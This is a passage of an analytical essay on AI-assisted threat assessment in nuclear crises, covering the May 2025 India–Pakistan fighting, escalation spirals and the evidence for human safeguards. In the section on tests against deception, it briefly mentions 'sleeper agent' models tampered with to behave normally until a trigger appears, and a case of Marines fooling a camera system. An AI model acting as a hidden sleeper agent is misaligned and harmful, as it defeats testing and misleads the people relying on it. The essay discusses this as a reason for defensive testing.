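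Holmes and Wheeler start from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Leaders can limit the damage if they are open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have helped cause that fear. Holmes and Wheeler call this security dilemma sensibility, which frightened leaders find difficult. Software feels no fear, and it can search large amounts of past and current data for patterns that analysts overlook. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* adds that AI could help people work out which of several motives lies behind an action. Holmes and Wheeler conclude that AI could help leaders take the adversary's perspective and find room for restraint.

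Their conditions are that people keep the judgement and the oversight, that software does not operate nuclear command and control, and that leaders still deal with one another directly, because software can't build trust between them. Holmes and Wheeler warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, with data crowding out the human contact that often resolves a crisis.

Their evidence consists of theory and thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. The value of the Able Archer example depends on a disputed history. If Miles is right that Soviet leaders were not close to striking in November 1983, a program that explained their fear would have averted less than it seems. In the Cuban crisis, a person explained the other side's thinking. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told Kennedy on 27 October 1962 that Khrushchev might withdraw the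 missiles if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. Thompson's advice came from knowing Khrushchev well, and a program could have used that knowledge only if somebody had written it down.

Taking the adversary's perspective can also lead analysts to miss a real attack. Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to consider whether an adversary is acting out of fear. Israeli analysts did so in October 1973 and wrongly concluded that Syria was building up its forces because it feared an Israeli attack.

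Johnson disagrees with Holmes and Wheeler more about how leaders will use what software writes than about what it can write. A language model can give one account of an adversary's plans with a percentage attached, or four accounts and the evidence that would distinguish them. A minister who receives all four may still read only the first.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed states fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* records that, for the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India. Some of Pakistan's other ballistic missiles can carry nuclear warheads, so an Indian analyst who saw launchers moving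 had good reason to want to know which missiles they carried.

Johnson himself cites reports that analytic tools clarified what was happening at Pakistani bases and so reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. If so, software helped prevent an error that people might otherwise have made. Indian officers have confirmed using AI. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said it helped with threat assessment, intelligence analysis and reviews of the previous three hours of fighting. Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?* quotes him as saying that a model using 26 years of data and live feeds was 94 per cent accurate in showing where a gun or missile unit would be along the border.

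This is limited evidence of benefit, because Sahni was praising his own army's tools and his figure concerns where a unit was, not what its commander had been ordered to do. An account of a particular movement that analysts had been about to misread would strengthen the case.

Precise information about bases also makes them easier to hit, and Pakistan could not see how Indian officers were interpreting the data. On the night of 9 May, explosions hit the Nur Khan airbase in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A former American official said that Pakistan's deepest fear was losing its nuclear command, and that it could have read the strike as a warning that India could destroy that command, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Why the White House stepped in to arrest escalating South Asian crisis*. Vice-President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco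 Rubio intervened soon afterwards. India may thus have become less uncertain about Pakistan while making Pakistan more afraid.

A better picture of the bases would not have settled the dispute behind the fighting either. Pakistan said the Pahalgam killings were a false-flag operation that India used to justify its attack. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) concludes from the two countries' conflicting accounts that perceptions drove the escalation more than objective conditions did.

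Pakistan is also developing such software. Its air force set up a centre in 2020 that works on automating threat recognition, according to South Asian Voices (2026). In a future crisis, each government may respond to warnings from its own software, and the other's software may then interpret those responses.

### When one side's precaution is the other side's evidence

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each think there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will attack, though neither intends to. Their warning software was trained on data from quiet years, when 90 per cent of countries that were preparing an attack moved forces out of their bases, compared with 10 per cent of countries that weren't, so each such move multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by 9. Both governments take a precaution when their estimate passes 30 per cent, and a bigger one when it passes 75 per cent. One day A's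 software mistakes an exercise by B for preparations to attack.

| What happens | A's estimate that B will attack | B's estimate that A will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 5% | 5% |
| A's software misreads B's exercise | 32% | 5% |
| A disperses its bombers | 32% | 32% |
| B disperses its missile launchers | 81% | 32% |
| A puts its missile crews on alert | 81% | 81% |
| B does the same | 97% | 81% |

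The software makes only one factual error, at the start. A's bombers and B's launchers did leave their bases, and the alerts were real. The later mistake is in the figure of 10 per cent, which comes from years when neither country had just alarmed the other. A country whose rival has dispersed its bombers may well move its own forces even if it has no plan to attack. If three-quarters of such countries would do so, an attacker is only 1.2 times as likely as they are to make the move (90 divided by 75).

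Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In this example, the difference reduces the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1.2.

With security dilemma sensibility, B would ask how likely a frightened country is to disperse its launchers even if it plans no attack, and would use 75 per cent instead of 10. A's dispersal would then raise B's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 5 per cent to 6, and B would leave its own launchers where they are. Software could help, but only if it has a record of its own side's moves and of when the adversary could have seen them. A system that tracks only the enemy cannot distinguish a response from an initiative.

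B's restraint then gives A evidence about B's intentions. A country planning to attack would have held back 10 per cent of the time and a frightened one 25 per cent, so A's estimate of the probability that B is planning to attack falls from 32 per cent to 16. Something similar may have happened during Able Archer, when Soviet aircraft in East Germany went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that the officers involved had acted correctly, but from instinct rather than informed guidance.

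With this correction, B's estimate would still be 6 per cent after the bombers had moved, even if A were planning an attack. An attacker that knows its rival makes allowances for fear can also present its preparations as a reaction. The figure of 75 per cent therefore needs evidence, but there are few crises from which to estimate it.

Other changes would stop the sequence without requiring B to trust A. Benjamin Zala, in another brief in Erskine's collection, suggests that AI could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. With that confidence, A could risk waiting at 32 per cent. Zala also warns that precise conventional missiles make nuclear deterrence more fragile, and the explosions at Nur Khan show why a government might not feel able to wait. A could also choose a precaution that would not help it attack, such as moving staff into shelters. Or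 B could have announced its exercise weeks earlier, with dates that A could check against the satellite images. A promise during the crisis would help less, because an attacker would make the same promise.

If each row of the table takes a day, B's exercise may finish on schedule before the governments reach the last row, and A will see the troops go home. With faster software and weapons, the governments could reach the last row before the exercise ends. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify and respond to a nuclear attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten.

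It is uncertain how likely such a spiral is before fighting starts. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that ignorance of an adversary's algorithms makes escalation more likely only once the two sides are fighting. If so, the spiral would be more likely to expand a limited war, as in May 2025, than to start one. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who also contributed to Erskine's collection, lists unintended interaction between two AI systems as a possible cause of mistaken decisions to use force, and proposes that close allies test their systems against one another. A government can't do this with an adversary's secret software, and AI Frontiers expects rival military systems to interact for the first time in a live crisis.

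### When the errors offset

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from outside the military and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working separately. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, perhaps because those people could tell when to ignore the AI.

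A person may judge better than the software because she has knowledge it lacks. Thompson knew Khrushchev, and the American energy experts who doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges knew centrifuges well. An analyst with the same reports as the machine can still catch its mistakes if she reads the reports before seeing its assessment, but she is likely to share any error they contain.

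Fake material can mislead people and machines in the same way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that AI-generated content spread false stories of victories in May 2025, and that mainstream media in both India and Pakistan broadcast them. It thought that such disinformation could have led to a nuclear confrontation, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash*. However, the Indian army chief said that Pakistan's head of military operations had raised no nuclear threat. If a model processes social media posts while a minister watches television, their assessments may agree because both rest on the same false story.

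Opposite biases can cancel out if someone weighs both judgements. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to be too mild and Gemini's too severe, and averaging them would have left an error of only 6 points. A frightened leader who consulted both models and believed the more alarming forecast would have taken on Gemini's full 55-point error, in addition to the effect of his own fear.

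Independent checking also has to come early. If an analyst in A had examined B's exercise without seeing the flag, she would probably have recognised it as an exercise, and the bombers would have stayed at their bases. Once the bombers have moved, an independent check of the photographs in B won't catch A's error, because the analyst will correctly report that the bombers are gone.

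## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

An independent check is most useful before anyone has acted on a warning, so safeguards for a crisis have to be quick as well as effective. Psychologists have run controlled tests of several safeguards that help individuals or small teams. The evidence for rules that bind institutions and governments comes mostly from a few historical cases.

### Training, and judging first

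Staff who know when a system tends to fail can check it more closely in those situations. Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and a colleague tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated plant using software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The West Point cadets, who had some AI training, followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, but the academy's choice of students may explain the difference.

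CSET recommends examinations for operators and regular recertification of the units that use such systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. This training takes no time during a crisis. But instructors can teach operators how often a system errs only if someone has measured it. They could teach, for example, that it mislabels one truck in 20 as a launcher, but nobody has figures for how often it misjudges a government's intentions.

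People who write down their own estimate before they see the machine's keep the two judgements separate. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos included this among three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 participants used the advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three methods reduced how often people followed wrong advice but didn't eliminate it, and people disliked the versions that worked best.

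Judging first can also make people too stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Asking them for a provisional answer first made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a related habit. In a simulated nuclear crisis, military and policy specialists tended to trust the AI when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it didn't. In the last of three rounds, the software also warned players where bias might enter their decisions. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in that round could have come from practice.

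An analyst who judges first has to read the raw reports, which may take an hour or more. A leader can do a shorter version in a minute by writing down her estimate of the chance of attack before opening the summary. If she writes 10 per cent, and the system's warnings are four times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not, a warning raises the chance to about 31 per cent. If her own estimate has risen to 80 per cent, she knows that something other than the warning has influenced her.

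### Numbers in place of words

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. American agencies now define such words as ranges of probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent.

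Numerical probabilities let readers combine a report with what they already know, and let someone check later whether the analysts were right. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in 2014. The forecasts were accurate, and when the analysts erred, they were mostly too cautious. These were routine forecasts, though, and analysts had more time for them than they would in a crisis.

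In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the old objection that a precise figure makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to gamble on it. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But having to produce the numbers themselves made professionals more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

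Several probability estimates can confuse a leader who doesn't know how to combine them. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, analysts gave President Barack Obama probabilities ranging from about 40 to 95 per cent that bin Laden was there. He said this amounted to a coin toss. The average would have been closer to 70 per cent, though averaging is only a rough guide when the analysts share the same evidence. Stating an estimate takes seconds, and agreeing beforehand how to combine several would take no time during the crisis.

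### Structured techniques for analysts

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures that make analysts write out their reasoning. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts list every plausible explanation, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should expose evidence that doesn't help them choose between explanations. For instance, Iraq's statement that its aluminium tubes were for rockets fitted equally well whether they were for rockets or uranium centrifuges.

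Controlled tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues gave people 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among people who had never worked as analysts. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned the technique. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

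One likely reason is that the technique counts evidence without weighting it by strength. Evidence that would be slightly surprising if an army were exercising gets much the same mark as evidence that would be almost impossible. The matrix also has no column for the base rate.

Mandel and his colleagues found that simple arithmetic worked much better. Many analysts had given probabilities for rival explanations that didn't add up to 100 per cent. Correcting this and then averaging the analysts' answers cut the average error by 61 per cent. A spreadsheet can do both in seconds, while a full matrix can take hours. But the researchers could calculate the right answer to their task, which isn't possible for a forecast of war, and averaging can't remove an error that all the analysts share.

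A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's prevailing view so that it doesn't go unchallenged. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's plan than when they heard the expert alone. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagreed prompted more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit may have been worthwhile, but in October 1973 Golda Meir would have learned more from one sentence on how the existing analysts were split than from an appointed critic, and adding it would have taken little time.

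### Lists for historical analogies

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy for bad analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody mentions a precedent, officials list its similarities to the present case and its differences. In *A Framework for Foresight*, Donato (2024) adds May's rule of thumb that officials should keep talking until they have at least three of each.

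Suppose a staff is discussing a neighbour's military build-up, and a language model has suggested October 1973 as the precedent. The similarities are that troops are massed at a border, officials say they are exercising, and the preparations go beyond a normal exercise. The differences might be that no second country is deploying, foreign advisers' families have stayed, and the threatened country has already called up its reserves. The staff would have to list as unclear whether the neighbour's leader thinks, as Sadat did, that a limited war could break a deadlock.

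Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change the group's mind. They named this question after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who put it to officials planning to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu in 1976. In the example, the staff might answer that they would expect war if the advisers' families left. They would then notice if the families did leave.

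Nobody appears to have tested the lists in a controlled experiment. Donato's success story is the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy's advisers examined each analogy and dropped several. This shows that leaders can do such work under pressure, but it is weak evidence for the method because the crisis came 24 years before the book, and Neustadt and May chose it knowing that it had ended well. Their rule of three is also easy to satisfy with superficial similarities. Still, a prepared staff could fill in the lists in perhaps 15 minutes.

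### Labels, sources and warnings of uncertainty

A label on AI-written text warns readers that nobody may have read the underlying sources. A framework accompanying President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI (NSM-25) forbade American agencies to circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. The rule appears to have been in force in spring 2026, when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in the usual format, but it may not have applied if the analyst had added other material. In June, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

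Listing sources helps only if somebody checks them. In an experiment published in 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more with citations, even randomly chosen ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A minister with ten minutes won't check, so a list of sources could make a bad summary more persuasive. An analyst with an hour could use the list to find out whether five reports all came from one informant.

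Some evidence supports having software express doubt in its answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Such phrases take little extra time to read, but they help only if the software expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Models that guess at half of the facts they don't know would need correcting first.

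### Tests against deception

Developers usually test software on data similar to its training data, but an adversary will try to supply something else. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, recounts a test in which eight Marines tried to get past a camera system trained to recognise people walking, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

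Marines need only an afternoon to devise ways to fool a camera, but testing an automated threat assessment means giving it false evidence about a whole army. Testers could use data from a real exercise with false signs of an invasion added, or data from a real invasion with signs removed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want tests for "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. They warn that such behaviour can stay hidden even when testers try to provoke it.

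All this work happens before a crisis, but the results can go out of date during one. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that testers can certify a system that learned from fixed data, but one that keeps learning from the battlefield may no longer be the system they tested. Replacing a model causes the same problem. NSPM-11 helps by barring suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge, but it also directs agencies to make the newest models available "without delay", which leaves less time for tests.

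### Why a human veto is weak

A veto lets a person reject what the software shows, but it doesn't protect against a threat the software missed. It also works badly when the software has chosen the evidence the person sees.

Suppose 20 independent reports arrive in a day. Ten are each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't, and the other ten are each half as likely, so together they leave the odds of an attack unchanged. But a program built to find signs of attack passes on only the first ten. An officer who reads them closely finds that all ten are accurate, and by Bayes' rule they multiply the odds by 1,024. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 that morning, he now thinks an attack is about as likely as not. He can veto the assessment, but he has no reason to. Reading the ten reports more carefully wouldn't correct his estimate, and ignoring half of them would bring it closer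 to the correct odds of 1 to 1,000.

The officer needs to see some of what the software left out. If it discarded 90 reports, 30 of which pointed to an exercise, and he read ten of the 90 at random, he would find at least one of the 30 about 99 times in 100. Reading ten might take him 15 minutes. Researchers do not seem to have tried this in a crisis exercise, so the case for it rests only on this calculation.

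### American rules on decision support

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to a Department of Defense summary, weapons must also be shown to work under realistic conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to decision support. Their proposal would make one named person accountable for each engagement, require human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, and require a readable record of the software's reasoning.

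These proposals suit targeting decisions better than early warning, because nobody formally approves the belief that war is coming. A stored record would help investigators afterwards, but it would help during the crisis only if somebody had time to read it.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It doesn't require the update to cover decision support. A separate instruction calls for a policy on AI in all national security systems, which may matter more because it would cover intelligence software. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods within 120 days and allows officials to classify them.

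Rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 report on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four of the ten officials in charge said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all the Pentagon's AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

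### Confirmation and decision time

A rule against using force in response to a single source of warning has the strongest record of any institutional safeguard. American officers used it to identify the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980.

Confirming a warning with ground radar takes time, because the radars detect a long-range missile late in its flight. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time to check. But most decisions in a crisis aren't so urgent. The Chinese ship would still have been at sea the next day, and phoning the analyst to ask how he knew about the cargo might have been enough.

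For intelligence about intentions, the rule should count origins, not reports, so that everything from Curveball would have counted as one source.

Waiting has also helped when no second sensor was available. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, but within minutes the trackers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It was a scientific rocket whose launch Norway had announced weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. Every famous case of waiting ended well, but all of them were false alarms, so they can't show how much harm waiting would do in a real attack.

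Governments can gain time by making their forces harder to destroy, so that they needn't respond before the first missile lands. Benjamin Zala, in Erskine's collection, would also restrict how officials use AI-assisted warnings, giving priority to tasks such as calculating how to evade an incoming attack. A mistaken evasive move does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

### Hotlines and promises between governments

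On 26 October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the next year. It proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were going to help the ship. Otherwise, Soviet officers watching them take off could have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

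A hotline takes minutes to use if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. An attacker can also use a hotline to lie. Hotlines work best when one government can explain a movement and the other can check the explanation, as Soviet officers could by watching where the aircraft went.

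In Lima in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. Chatham House suggests that the other nuclear-armed states could join the promise or make their own.

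Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would cover conventional as well as nuclear force. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in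 charge of military AI*.

Both promises concern the order to use force, so a leader could keep them and still order a strike because of a false automated warning. They also don't cover alerts, which can frighten an adversary long before anyone gives that order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios together might be a more useful next step than a broader promise, and neither side would have to reveal its software.

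### The cost of doing without the software

Supporters of these systems reply that removing or slowing them also leads to deaths. In October 1973 Israel needed about two days to mobilise its reserves and had less than one day's warning. A program that brought the dissenting reports together might have provided the missing day. Chatham House argues that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and calm a crisis. That is plausible, but if software saves a government five minutes and the government then shortens its own deadline by five minutes, it gains no time.

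The reply is right about misses. In the earlier example of 2,000 tense situations, 200 of which led to an attack, an analyst working alone who is as accurate as the machine will miss 20 attacks. If she and the machine judge separately, and the government takes precautions whenever either flags a threat, it will miss only 2. It will also respond to 342 false alarms instead of 180, or nine more for each extra attack it catches. Those extra false alarms are well worth accepting if the precaution is calling reservists to their depots, but would be terrible if it is a missile strike.

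For a strike, the government could require the analyst and the software to agree, in which case nine warnings in ten would be correct. The same software can work for both rules, but only if the analyst reads the reports before she sees its answer.
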